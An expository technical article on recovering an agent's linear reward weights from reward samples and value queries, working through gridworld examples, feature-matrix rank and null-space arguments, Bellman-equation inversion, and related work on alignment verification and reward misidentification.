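# Recovering linear reward weights from reward samples and value queries

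## What does it mean to recover an agent's reward weights?

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each situation an agent can be in, and the agent acts to gather as much reward as it can over time. The reward function is linear when that number is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of the situation, such as whether a patch of ground is water or how far a car is from the edge of its lane. Each feature's weight determines how much it raises or lowers the reward.

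Recovering an agent's reward weights means working them out from the agent's answers. A tester who knows the features but not the weights asks the agent what reward it attaches to certain situations, or how well it expects to do starting from them, and then solves for the weights. The problem comes from research on AI alignment, which studies whether AI systems pursue what people want them to.

### States, actions and values

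The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. Its parts are easiest to see in a gridworld, a board of cells, here coloured green, white or blue, on which the agent occupies one cell at a time. A *state* is a full description of the situation, which here is just the agent's cell. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. Here it can step up, down, left or right, and a step off the edge leaves it where it was. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. Moves on this board are deterministic, so a step towards an adjacent cell reaches it with probability 1. On slippery ground, the same step might succeed with probability 0.8 and leave the agent in place with probability 0.2. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Part of a policy might be to step onto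 a green cell whenever one is adjacent.

The *reward* in this world is 50 on a green cell, −1 on a white cell and −50 on a blue cell, and the episode ends on green. One white cell, at the edge of the board, and one blue cell adjoin green. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three numbers in a case called island navigation, where green is the goal and blue is water. There the numbers are the tester's and set the standard for the agent, whereas in the coloured world they are the agent's and the tester has to find them. An earlier version of the island, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), also gives 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, but stepping into the water ends the episode, whereas the agent in the coloured world can continue after entering a blue cell.

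An agent that plans ahead has to weigh rewards now against rewards later. It does this with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 counts for 45 when it is one step away and 40.5 when it is two steps away. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the agent never stops and encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner. 1 − γ can also be interpreted as the chance that the process ends at the next step. Brown and colleagues don't give a discount factor for the island, so this example uses 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple.

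The *state value* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward under a given policy. The *state-action value* Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose the agent acts optimally. On green it collects 50 and stops, so V = 50. On the white cell beside green it collects −1 now and 50 one step later, which makes −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. On the blue cell beside green the sum is −50 + 45 = −5. If the agent on the white cell wastes its first move by bumping into the edge of the board, it collects −1 and still has 44 ahead of it, so that Q = −1 + 0.9 × 44 = 38.6. All these sums follow one pattern, a form of the Bellman equation:

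Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the transition probabilities. There is no second term on green, because the episode ends there.

These values depend on when the agent receives its reward. Brown and colleagues include the starting state's reward in its value. In Murphy's example gridworld, the agent receives its reward on entering a cell, and cells that end the episode have value 0. Under that convention, the green cell would have value 0 and the white cell beside it 50, so a tester who mixes up the two conventions will solve the wrong equations.

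### Features, weights and the feature matrix

Each state s has a list of k feature values, φ(s). Here k = 3, with one feature per colour, and each feature is an indicator, equal to 1 if the cell has that colour and 0 otherwise. With the colours in the order green, white, blue, the agent's *reward weights* are w = (50, −1, −50). The reward is the dot product R(s) = w·φ(s), which is the sum of each weight times its feature. Some papers call w the task vector or task embedding and write it as z.

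| Cell | Features φ(s) | Reward R(s) | Optimal value V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | (1, 0, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| White, beside green | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 44 |
| Blue, beside green | (0, 0, 1) | −50 | −5 |

Features can take values other than 0 and 1. A marsh cell, half land and half water, could have the features (0, 0.5, 0.5), and its reward would be −0.5 − 25 = −25.5.

The *feature matrix* Φ stacks the feature vectors, one row per state, and the product Φw lists the rewards of all the states. Rows are *linearly independent* when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The green, white and blue rows are linearly independent, but adding the marsh row changes that because it equals half the white row plus half the blue row. Anyone who knows the rewards of white and blue can therefore compute the reward of the marsh without asking for it. The *rank* of Φ is the largest number of linearly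 independent rows. For this board the rank is 3, with or without the marsh and however many white cells there are.

The rank also equals the largest number of linearly independent columns, so it can be smaller than the number of features but never larger. Suppose the tester adds a fourth feature to the three-colour board, "dry land", equal to 1 on green and white cells and 0 on blue ones. Its column is the sum of the green and white columns, so the rank stays at 3 while the number of weights rises to 4. The weights (50, −1, −50, 0) and (49, −2, −50, 1) then give every cell the same reward. Their difference, (−1, −1, 0, 1), lies in the *null space* of Φ, the set of changes to the weights that leave the reward of every state unchanged. The tester cannot distinguish two sets of weights that differ by such a change by asking about these states' rewards.

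Values are also weighted sums when the policy is fixed. An agent that steps from white onto green meets one white cell now and one green cell a step later. Its discounted feature totals are (0.9, 1, 0), and their dot product with w is 45 − 1 = 44, the value in the table. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) calls these totals *successor features*. The totals depend on the environment and the policy, while the weights specify the reward. Barreto and colleagues separated the two so that an agent could reuse what it had learned when only its task changed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) relates its assumption of linear rewards to this line of work. A tester cannot apply the formula directly, however, because an optimal policy depends on the weights the tester is trying to find.

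### What linearity allows and what it rules out

Barreto and colleagues call the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features "not restrictive", because nothing limits what a feature may be. If one feature equals the reward, a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others reproduces any reward function exactly. Brown and colleagues argue similarly that features can be arbitrarily complex nonlinear functions of the state, and add that their results also hold for rewards that depend on the action and the next state.

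This argument matters in practice because the last layer of a neural network often just computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used this fact in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* to build a reward function for Atari games. They trained a network on recorded play, froze every layer except the last, and used the activations of the last hidden layer as φ(s). The reward they inferred was linear in those activations, even though the activations were a complicated function of the pixels on the screen.

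The argument has a gap when applied to recovery. A modeller may choose any features, but a tester must know φ before asking the first question, and a tester who could write down a feature equal to the agent's reward would already know that reward. Once φ is fixed, the agent's reward must lie in the *span of the features*, the set of all reward functions that some choice of weights can produce. For example, three colour indicators give every white cell the same reward, so the reward of an agent that prefers white cells with a view of the sea lies outside their span.

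Interactions between features cause the same problem. Take an animal that gains from being at the water only when it is thirsty, and let the two features be "at the water" and "thirsty". Being at the water without thirst earns nothing, and neither does being thirsty away from the water, so both weights must be 0. The weighted sum is then also 0 when the animal is thirsty and at the water. Adding the product of the two features as a third feature fixes this, but the tester has to think of including it. Barreto and colleagues instead keep the original features and let the weights change with the animal's needs, so that each w defines a new task. That works for a designer who knows when the task has changed, but a tester who asks questions both before and after a change would be combining answers that belong to different weights. *Successor features* also require rewards to be linear in the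 features, and *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) counts this as a practical limitation of the framework for arbitrary reward functions.

Some goals can't be expressed with any choice of state features because they concern more than the current state. Murphy's example is that in the video game Minecraft, it can be hard to tell from a single state whether the agent has sheared a sheep to get wool. Including more of the past in the state can help in such cases. A Markov reward depends only on the present step, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves, for each of three types of task, that no Markov reward exists for some combinations of task and environment. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could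 do as well as what it does. If an agent pursues a goal that no Markov reward can express, there are no weights w for a tester to recover, whatever the features.

### The tester's problem and where it arose

The tester knows φ(s) for every state, and the agent's reward is w·φ(s) for some w that the tester does not know. The tester can ask for R(s) at a chosen state (a *reward query*) or for V(s) or Q(s,a) (a *value query*). To use values, the tester also needs γ and the transition probabilities. In the coloured world, one reward query per colour gives the three weights directly, because each cell has only one nonzero feature. In general, each reward gives one linear equation in k unknowns. The number of reward queries that suffice is the rank of Φ. The tester may need more value queries than that, because it must first convert values into rewards.

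Brown, Schneider and colleagues came to this problem while trying to design a "driver's test" for agents, a small set of questions that a person can put to any agent to check whether its policy is optimal under that person's own reward function. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) credits them with the first formal statement of this verification problem. Checking the agent's behaviour in every state takes a lot of work even on a board and is impossible on a road, so they looked for conditions under which a few questions are enough. Their main theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally for its own reward and shares linear features with the tester. It covers four kinds of access: to the agent's weights, rewards, values, and preferences between trajectories (sequences of states). If the tester has the weights, they can check them directly. For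 rewards and values, the proof first recovers the weights and then applies the same check.

So recovery entered the literature as a step in a proof about alignment. Brown and colleagues distinguish their project from reward learning because verification need not find the agent's exact reward function. Their methods based on rewards and values still recover it, up to changes in the null space.

Inverse reinforcement learning is an older, similar problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to recover a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used an expert's demonstrations for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off different aims. They also assumed a reward that is linear in known features. Both papers learn from actions rather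 than from reward samples and value queries, and many reward functions lead to the same actions. For example, doubling the weights to (100, −2, −100) changes no optimal move in the coloured world, but a single reward query on the green cell would distinguish the two agents, because the answer would be 50 for one and 100 for the other.

Getting this extra information requires more access to the agent. Anyone who can watch an agent can collect demonstrations, but reward and value queries require what Brown and colleagues call an explicit agent, one that can report its reward or value function as numbers. The tester also has to be able to trust those numbers, because the equations assume they are correct.

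## How many exact reward samples are needed?

If the tester can trust every answer and knows nothing about the weights beforehand, learning the reward of every state takes exactly rank(Φ) queries. Brown and colleagues describe the rank as the number of queries required, but their proof shows only that this many are enough. Proving that fewer are not enough takes a separate short argument.

### Why rank(Φ) queries are enough

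Call the rank r, and let the tester pick r states s₁, …, s_r whose rows in Φ are linearly independent. The row of any other state s must be a weighted sum of these r rows, since otherwise Φ would have r + 1 independent rows. So there are numbers c₁, …, c_r with

φ(s) = c₁φ(s₁) + … + c_rφ(s_r)

and taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

R(s) = c₁R(s₁) + … + c_rR(s_r).

The tester can compute c₁, …, c_r from the features alone, so after r answers the tester knows the reward of every state, even without working out w.

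Brown and colleagues solve for the weights instead. They stack the sampled rewards into a vector and the sampled rows into a matrix, which gives the linear system

R_sample = Φ_sample w.

This system has exactly one solution if Φ_sample has rank k, the number of features.

In the coloured world, one query per colour makes Φ_sample the identity matrix, so the answers 50, −1 and −50 are the weights. Suppose the tester asks about the marsh cell, with features (0, 0.5, 0.5), instead of the blue one. The equations become

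w_green = 50

w_white = −1

0.5 w_white + 0.5 w_blue = −25.5

and substituting −1 for w_white in the marsh equation gives w_blue = −50. The tester can also get the blue reward without the weights. The blue row is twice the marsh row minus the white row, so the reward is 2 × (−25.5) − (−1) = −50.

### Why fewer queries are not enough

Suppose the tester asks about only m states, with m smaller than r. Their rows span at most m dimensions, so some other state, s*, has a row φ(s*) outside that span. Let v be φ(s*) minus its projection onto the span. Then v is orthogonal to every sampled row but not to φ(s*). For any nonzero t, agents with weights w and w + tv give the same answer at every sampled state, because φ(sᵢ)·v = 0 there. At s* their rewards differ by t φ(s*)·v, which can be made as large as one likes by choosing a large enough t. For example, a tester who asks only about green and white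 gets the same answers, 50 and −1, from an agent with weights (50, −1, −50) and from one with weights (50, −1, 1000), which would go straight to the water.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. Suppose a tester runs any such strategy on the agent with weights w, and we build v from the m states the tester asks about. If the tester then runs the same strategy on the agent with weights w + tv, the first question is the same because it doesn't depend on any answers. The answer is also the same, so the next question is the same, and so on through all m questions. The tester therefore reaches the same conclusion about both agents and is wrong about at least one of them. This argument works for every w, so m answers are never enough to determine all of an agent's rewards.

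Picking the questions at random doesn't help either. Suppose the agent's weights come from a normal distribution that allows every combination of weights. After m answers, the reward at s* still has a continuous range of possible values, so any guess is right with probability 0, whichever states the tester picked.

A more general version of this result comes from information-based complexity, the field that studies how many measurements a numerical problem requires. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) explains how to replace an adaptive method for a linear problem with a fixed list of measurements. The list consists of the measurements the method would make if the input were zero, and the same list is used for every input. In reward recovery, the zero input is an agent whose weights are all 0.

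The theory also covers a tester who would accept approximate rewards and knows, say, that every weight lies between −50 and 50. This set of weights is convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its members) and symmetric (it contains the negative of each member). According to *On the power of adaption and randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024), adaptive questions reduce the smallest worst-case error that deterministic methods can achieve on such sets by a factor of two at most. When a method may make random choices, adaptive questions can reduce the expected error by a factor that grows like √n, or even like n, with the number of measurements n. However, the examples that achieve this have exponentially more unknowns than measurements, and they allow any weighted sum of the unknowns as a measurement, while a tester can use only the weighted sums that actual states provide.

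### Choosing the states

The tester needs r states with independent rows and finds them by Gaussian elimination, going through the states one at a time. From each new row, the tester subtracts multiples of the remainders of earlier rows, and keeps the state if anything is left. Suppose the order is white, marsh, blue, green. The tester keeps white, whose row is (0, 1, 0). Subtracting half of that row from the marsh row leaves (0, 0, 0.5), so the tester keeps marsh too. Subtracting twice that remainder from the blue row leaves nothing, so the tester skips blue. Green shares no features with the others, so the tester keeps it and the set is complete.

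Another method, pivoted QR factorisation, compares all the rows before choosing. It picks the longest row and subtracts from every other row its projection onto that row. It then picks the longest remainder and repeats the process until all the remainders are zero. The rows of the three pure colours have length 1 and the marsh row has length 0.71, so it picks green, white and blue and leaves out the marsh. With exact answers, both sets of states give the same weights. If the answers contain errors, the second set is safer, because the first uses the marsh, where an error of 1 in the answer would cause an error of 2 in the blue weight.

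*Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction* (Manohar, Brunton and colleagues, 2017) uses pivoted QR to decide where to put sensors. The algebra is the same as the tester's, because a sensor's reading is a weighted sum of known patterns at that location, and the unknown weights are the same everywhere. Finding the best set of locations would require searching every combination, so pivoted QR chooses locations greedily instead. Its running time is proportional to the number of locations times the square of the number of patterns. In a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, 42 patterns required 42 sensors, out of about 90,000 grid points. The reconstruction was approximate because the patterns capture only nearly all of the flow, whereas the features fully capture a reward that is exactly linear in them.

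The count of r queries also depends on the tester being able to choose the states. If the samples come from random cells and the three colours are equally common, it takes 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 samples on average to see all of them. If only one cell in a hundred is blue, it takes 100 samples on average to see the first blue one. The rank is still 3, but most of the samples give rewards the tester already knows.

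### Features that depend on one another

Like the "dry land" feature, a constant feature adds a weight without raising the rank. Suppose a designer gives every cell a fourth feature equal to 1, to penalize each time step. The rows for green, white and blue become (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the constant column is the sum of the three colour columns. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1, −1), so raising every colour weight by 1 and lowering the constant weight by 1 changes no cell's reward. Three queries still give the reward of every cell, but no number of queries on this board can determine all four weights.

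To deal with this, Brown and colleagues have the tester remove feature columns that are weighted sums of the others, one at a time, until the remaining columns are independent. Removing the constant gives weights of 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue. Removing the green column instead gives −51 for white, −100 for blue and 50 for the constant. A green cell then earns 50 from the constant alone, a white cell earns −51 + 50 = −1, and a blue cell earns −100 + 50 = −50, as before.

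Either set of weights is safe for checking alignment on this board. Each state has the same reward under both sets, so each policy has the same value and the optimal policies are the same. Brown and colleagues' test compares discounted feature totals, which are sums of rows of Φ, so changing the weights by a vector in the null space of Φ does not affect the result.

The tester can't read an individual weight as the importance of that feature to the agent. The weight of white is −1 in one solution and −51 in the other. But the weights of white and blue differ by 49 in both solutions, because this difference equals the difference between the rewards of two actual cells. In general, the answers determine a combination of weights only if its coefficients form a vector in the span of the rows of Φ.

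### Moving to a new environment

Dropping a column is harmless only as long as the features keep the same relationship. Suppose the agent moves to a board with purple cells, and there is no feature for purple, so that their row is (0, 0, 0, 1). Three sets of weights that agree on every cell of the old board now disagree:

| Weights (green, white, blue, constant) | Green | White | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
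| (50, −1, −50, 0) | 50 | −1 | −50 | 0 |
| (51, 0, −49, −1) | 50 | −1 | −50 | −1 |
| (0, −51, −100, 50) | 50 | −1 | −50 | 50 |

A tester who removed the constant would predict 0 for purple, and one who removed green would predict 50, but neither would have evidence for the prediction.

The same thing happens when two features merely coincide. In a test world where every red tile is covered in lava and there is lava nowhere else, the red and lava features are both 1 or both 0 in every state. If the agent gives −10 as the reward of a red lava tile, the (red, lava) weights (−10, 0), (0, −10) and (−5, −5) all fit. Software that solves such systems often returns (−5, −5), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For a red tile without lava, the three solutions predict rewards of −10, 0 and −5, respectively. Removing the lava column amounts to choosing (−10, 0), so the tester would conclude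 that the agent avoids red, although it may only be avoiding lava.

The old answers determine the reward of a new state s′ if φ(s′) lies in the span of the rows of Φ. If it lies outside, they don't restrict the new reward, because some v in the null space of Φ has φ(s′)·v ≠ 0, and adding a multiple of v to the weights can produce any reward at s′. The tester can check this before the move by adding the rows of the new environment to Φ and recomputing the rank. The increase in rank is the number of extra reward queries needed. In the lava example the rank goes from 1 to 2, so one question about a red tile without lava is enough if the agent can answer questions about states outside the test world.

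### What happened when linked features separated

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied this problem from the robot's side in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot receives a reward function that a designer wrote for one environment, and has to infer what the designer really wants. This training world contains dirt, grass and a target, but the robot later encounters lava. In one experiment, the lava feature is 0 everywhere in the training world, so its column of Φ is all zeros and any lava weight fits. In another, two sensors each report the type of terrain. They always agree in training, so their six features have rank 3. In the test world, one sensor reports lava as grass and the other reports it as the target.

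Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot keep a probability distribution over weights instead of dropping a column. In this distribution, weights that would have led to similar behaviour in training are equally likely. The robot then planned for the worst reward among a sample of these weights. The test worlds were 5% lava, and robots that planned this way entered it less often than robots that took the designer's reward literally. The same was true in a harder version with 50-dimensional observations and no lava feature, although the advantage was less clear when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier.

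Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Such caution depends on prior assumptions too. In the red lava example, the weights that fit are all those of the form (−10 + t, −t). Without limits on t, the reward of a red tile without lava has no lower bound, so planning for the worst case is meaningless. If the tester knows that neither weight is positive, t lies between 0 and 10 and the reward of that tile lies between −10 and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing a misspecified reward, and a tester who can make reward queries needs only one well-chosen query to remove the need for caution. The reward functions in their paper were linear, and a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also assumes a reward linear in pre-specified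 features.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage such a mix-up can do when the reward comes from learning. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot trajectories, each labelled according to a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

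| Task | Correct on unseen comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward scored the bad policy at 277 and the good one at only 124, so poor policy training doesn't explain the gap. Most training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

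These networks were nonlinear and learned from preferences, so the rank theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but two of the findings carry over to linear recovery. First, accuracy on unseen comparisons did not reveal the problem, because those comparisons came from the same sort of trajectories, in which the linked features still moved together. A tester who checks recovered weights against more states of the test world will likewise find perfect agreement, whichever column is missing. Second, when Tien and colleagues removed features that have no effect on the true reward, performance improved drastically on the arm task but did not improve on the feeding task, because the misleading correlation there involved a feature that does matter. They knew which features were irrelevant because they had written the true reward themselves, but a tester who drops a dependent column doesn't know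 whether that feature is irrelevant.

Choosing questions actively can help if the data contain some cases in which the features differ. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six gridworld tasks for *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. If every recorded run goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success as well as reaching the goal does. Their method selects the recordings expected to be most informative about the reward and sorts them into a full ranking. It had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. On one that involved crossing lava, it scored 17.65, against 8.70 for standard preference learning. Chen and colleagues ran each method five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

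Their result is consistent with the finding that adaptive questions can't reduce the number of samples needed below the rank. In preference learning, the learner has to find rare cases among many ordinary ones, and well-chosen comparisons reveal them sooner. When answers are exact and linear, one state in which the water is still away from the goal would be enough, and the tester can find that state from Φ before asking any questions.

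If no such state exists, someone has to create one or supply a different kind of information. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tried creating one with a robot arm near a laptop and a cup. None of the models learned from corrections to the arm's movements that the laptop itself was what mattered. When the person instead moved the laptop away as a correction, one of the models learned a feature close to the true one. Moving the laptop adds a row to Φ that the original scene lacked.

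*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models for language models. Its theoretical analysis assumes altered answers that differ from the originals in one attribute that matters and in nothing else. If the reward is linear and the attribute goes from 0 to 1, the reward changes by exactly that attribute's weight. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) keeps the scenes unchanged and asks people for their reasons. In one of its examples, size and colour are perfectly correlated, so a model that uses only colour makes no errors in training. A stated reason can show which attribute matters without any new state, because it gives information about the weights themselves.

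### When prior knowledge beats the rank

The proof that fewer than r queries are not enough adds an arbitrary multiple of v to the agent's weights. This step can fail if the tester knows that some weights are impossible. Suppose the features are dense, the rank is 3, and the tester knows that each weight is a whole number from 0 to 9. If one state has the features (1, 10, 100), its reward is w₁ + 10w₂ + 100w₃. An answer of 472 then means that the weights are (2, 7, 4), so one query is enough instead of three. Changing the weights by (10, −1, 0) would leave the answer at 472, but it would make the first weight 12, which is above the limit of 9.

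More generally, when there are finitely many possible weight vectors, one query is enough if some state gives each vector a different reward. Whether such a state exists depends on the features. On a board with three colour indicators, each answer reveals only one of the three digits, so the tester still needs three queries. Two would be too few because there are 1,000 possible sets of weights, and two answers with 10 possible values each can distinguish at most 100 cases.

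Another common assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few weights are nonzero. There is often reason to expect this. For instance, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* analyzes a reward model that can use every attribute and every product of two attributes. If five attributes matter and five don't, the model has 55 terms, and the true reward uses at most 15 of them.

With dense features, sparsity can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose there are 64 features, at most one of which has a nonzero weight, and that one state has the features (1, 1, …, 1) and another has (1, 2, …, 64). If the answers are −50 and −850, their ratio is 17, so feature 17 has weight −50, and we have found all the weights with two queries instead of 64. More generally, two different weight vectors with at most K nonzero weights each differ in at most 2K places, so they can't give the same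 answers if every set of 2K columns of Φ_sample is linearly independent. This requires at least 2K queries, and 2K are enough if the features are suitable.

Finding the sparse solution can still be slow, because the obvious method tries every possible set of nonzero weights. Compressed sensing avoids this search by choosing, among all weights that fit, those with the smallest sum of absolute values. But Manohar and colleagues report that the number of measurements it needs grows like K log(k/K), and that each measurement has to mix many features. In their example, 256 randomly timed samples were enough to reconstruct a 4,096-point signal made up of three cosine waves.

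If the assumption is wrong, the smaller number of samples is not enough, and the tester may not notice. For example, if features 10 and 24 both have weight −50, the two states with dense features return −100 and −1,700, and the tester wrongly concludes that feature 17 has weight −100. A further query at a state with features (1, 4, 9, …, 64²) would reveal the mistake, because it would return −33,800 instead of the expected −28,900. Assuming sparsity doesn't identify the weights in the red lava example either. The weights (−10, 0) and (0, −10) are both sparser than (−5, −5), but they are as sparse as each other, and all three have the same sum of absolute values.

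With indicator features, sparsity does not reduce the number of queries needed in the worst case. Manohar and colleagues note that measuring a single coefficient of a signal provides no information about the others, and a query about a single-colour cell measures just one weight. If the board has 64 colours and the first 63 answers are all 0, the last weight could still be anything. If exactly one weight is known to be nonzero and is equally likely to belong to any colour, a tester who stops at the first nonzero answer needs 32.5 queries on average. Reacting to the answers does help in this case, because the set of weight vectors with a single nonzero entry is not convex.

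## How many value queries are needed?

A tester who can ask only for values has to separate a state's own reward from the rewards that follow it. Brown and colleagues do this by rearranging the Bellman equation:

R(s) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

The tester asks for Q(s,a) and for V(s′) at each state s′ that action a can lead to. It then averages the V(s′) using the transition probabilities, multiplies the average by γ and subtracts the result from Q(s,a). Any action works, even a bad one, because Q(s,a) already accounts for where the action leads.

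### The bound and what it gives on the coloured board

Let d_max be the largest number of possible next states, over all states and actions. One reward then costs at most d_max + 1 queries: one for Q(s,a) and up to d_max for the next states. The tester needs the rewards of rank(Φ) states with linearly independent rows, so

rank(Φ)(d_max + 1)

value queries are enough. With k features, this is at most k(d_max + 1).

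In the coloured world, moves are deterministic, so d_max = 1 and the bound is 3 × 2 = 6. Suppose the tester asks for V(green), Q(white, toward green) and Q(blue, toward green), and gets the answers 50, 44 and −5. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are

R(green) = 50

R(white) = 44 − 0.9 × 50 = −1

R(blue) = −5 − 0.9 × 50 = −50

These are the agent's weights, and the tester found them with three queries instead of six. The episode ends on green, so there is no next state to ask about and the value of green equals its reward. Green is also the next state for both white and blue, so the tester can use the answer 50 in all three equations.

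No method can recover every agent's rewards with fewer than rank(Φ) value queries. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions. Then the possible weights divide into finitely many regions, with one policy optimal throughout each region. Take weights w in the interior of a region. While the policy stays the same, every value is a weighted sum of rewards, so fewer than rank(Φ) answers leave some change v to the weights that affects none of the answers but does affect the reward of some state. If t > 0 is small enough, w + tv lies in the same region, and the tester can't distinguish an agent with weights w from one with weights w + tv, even by choosing each question based on earlier answers. With reward queries, t could be arbitrarily large, but with value queries a large t might change the agent's policy and therefore its answers.

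### Saving queries

The bound counts a next state every time it appears. A tester who records the answers needs only rank(Φ) queries for Q, plus one query for V at each distinct next state. If there are 100 states, the rank is 3, and any action can lead to any state, the bound is 3 × 101 = 303 queries, but 103 are enough.

In a smaller example, the ground is slippery, and a step leaves the agent in place with probability 0.2. Here d_max = 2 and the bound is nine, but the tester needs only five answers: V at green, white and blue, and Q for the step toward green from white and from blue. If the tester also knows that this step is the agent's best action in both white and blue, then Q for the step equals V in each cell, so three answers are enough.

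The tester can also choose the action with the fewest possible next states. Bumping into the edge from the white cell has only one outcome, even on slippery ground. On the original board, Q(white, bump) = 38.6 and V(white) = 44, so the reward is again 38.6 − 0.9 × 44 = −1. For a robot arm, holding still may have one outcome while reaching for a cup has hundreds, and the tester can recover the same reward from either action if the reward depends only on the state.

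If a small error is acceptable, the tester can skip very unlikely next states. When all rewards lie between −50 and 50 and γ = 0.9, no value exceeds 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 in magnitude. Leaving out a next state that has probability 0.001 therefore changes the recovered reward by at most 0.9 × 0.001 × 500 = 0.45.

### Having only Q or only V

An optimal agent always takes the action with the highest Q, so V(s′) is the maximum of Q(s′,a′) over the actions a′. A tester who can ask only for Q can replace each query for V with one query per action. With A actions, this takes at most rank(Φ)(A·d_max + 1) queries, or 15 on the coloured board. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the same inversion, R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)], and proves that Q is the only optimal state-action value function for the resulting reward.

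Taking the maximum is wrong if the agent's Q describes a policy that is not optimal. The equation with both Q and V holds for any policy, as long as Q and V refer to the same one.

With only V, the tester has to use

R(s) = V(s) − γ max E[V(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions. For the white cell this is 44 − 0.9 × 50 = −1, but only if none of the cell's other neighbours has a value above 50. A tester who doesn't know which action is best has to ask about all the neighbours, so the bound is again rank(Φ)(A·d_max + 1).

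Having Q rather than only V matters more when rewards depend on the action. With Q, the tester can compute the reward of each action a from Q(s,a), but with only V, it can compute the reward of the best action alone. For any other action b, it learns only that R(s,b) is at most V(s) − γE[V(s′)], since otherwise b would be better than the best action.

### When the tester knows the policy

If the tester knows the policy π behind the values, there is no need to recover the rewards one at a time. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under π, with a row of zeros for each state that ends the episode, and let v be the list of state values. The Bellman equation for all states at once is

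v = Φw + γP_π v,

and solving for v gives

v = (I − γP_π)^(-1) Φw.

Each row of the matrix Ψ = (I − γP_π)^(-1)Φ is the successor feature vector of one state, so the tester knows every coefficient in these equations.

The matrix I − γP_π has an inverse because γ is less than 1. If (I − γP_π)x = 0 for some vector x, then x = γP_π x. Each entry of P_π x is an average of entries of x, or 0 where the episode ends. So the largest entry of x in absolute value is at most γ times itself, which is possible only if x = 0. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses this inverse to show that rewards and Q-values correspond one to one under a fixed policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states the same result for bounded rewards without requiring a finite number of states.

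Ψ therefore has the same rank as Φ. Multiplying a vector by an invertible matrix gives zero only if the vector is zero, so Ψc = 0 exactly when Φc = 0. The two matrices have the same null space and, since they have the same number of columns, the same rank. So rank(Φ) value queries are enough, however many next states each action has. If every action has 1,000 possible outcomes and the rank is 3, the tester needs 3 queries, while the bound from the Bellman inversion is 3,003. But because the null spaces are equal, values can't separate features that rewards can't separate, such as the constant and the three colours.

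The tester has to choose states with independent rows in Ψ, which need not be independent in Φ. Take a white cell next to green and a second white cell one step further away, and suppose that the agent walks straight to green. Both cells have the features (0, 1, 0), so reward queries at the two cells would give the same answer twice. Their successor features are (0.9, 1, 0) and (0.81, 1.9, 0), and their values are 44 and 38.6:

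0.9 w_green + w_white = 44

0.81 w_green + 1.9 w_white = 38.6

Subtracting 0.9 times the first equation from the second gives w_white = −1, and then w_green = 50, so the tester has found the weight of green without asking about a green cell.

### Why an unknown policy is a problem

An optimal agent's policy depends on its weights, so a tester who doesn't know the weights usually doesn't know Ψ either. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) defines the optimal policy for weights z as the one that picks the action that maximizes ψ(s,a)·z, where ψ(s,a) is the vector of successor features under that same policy.

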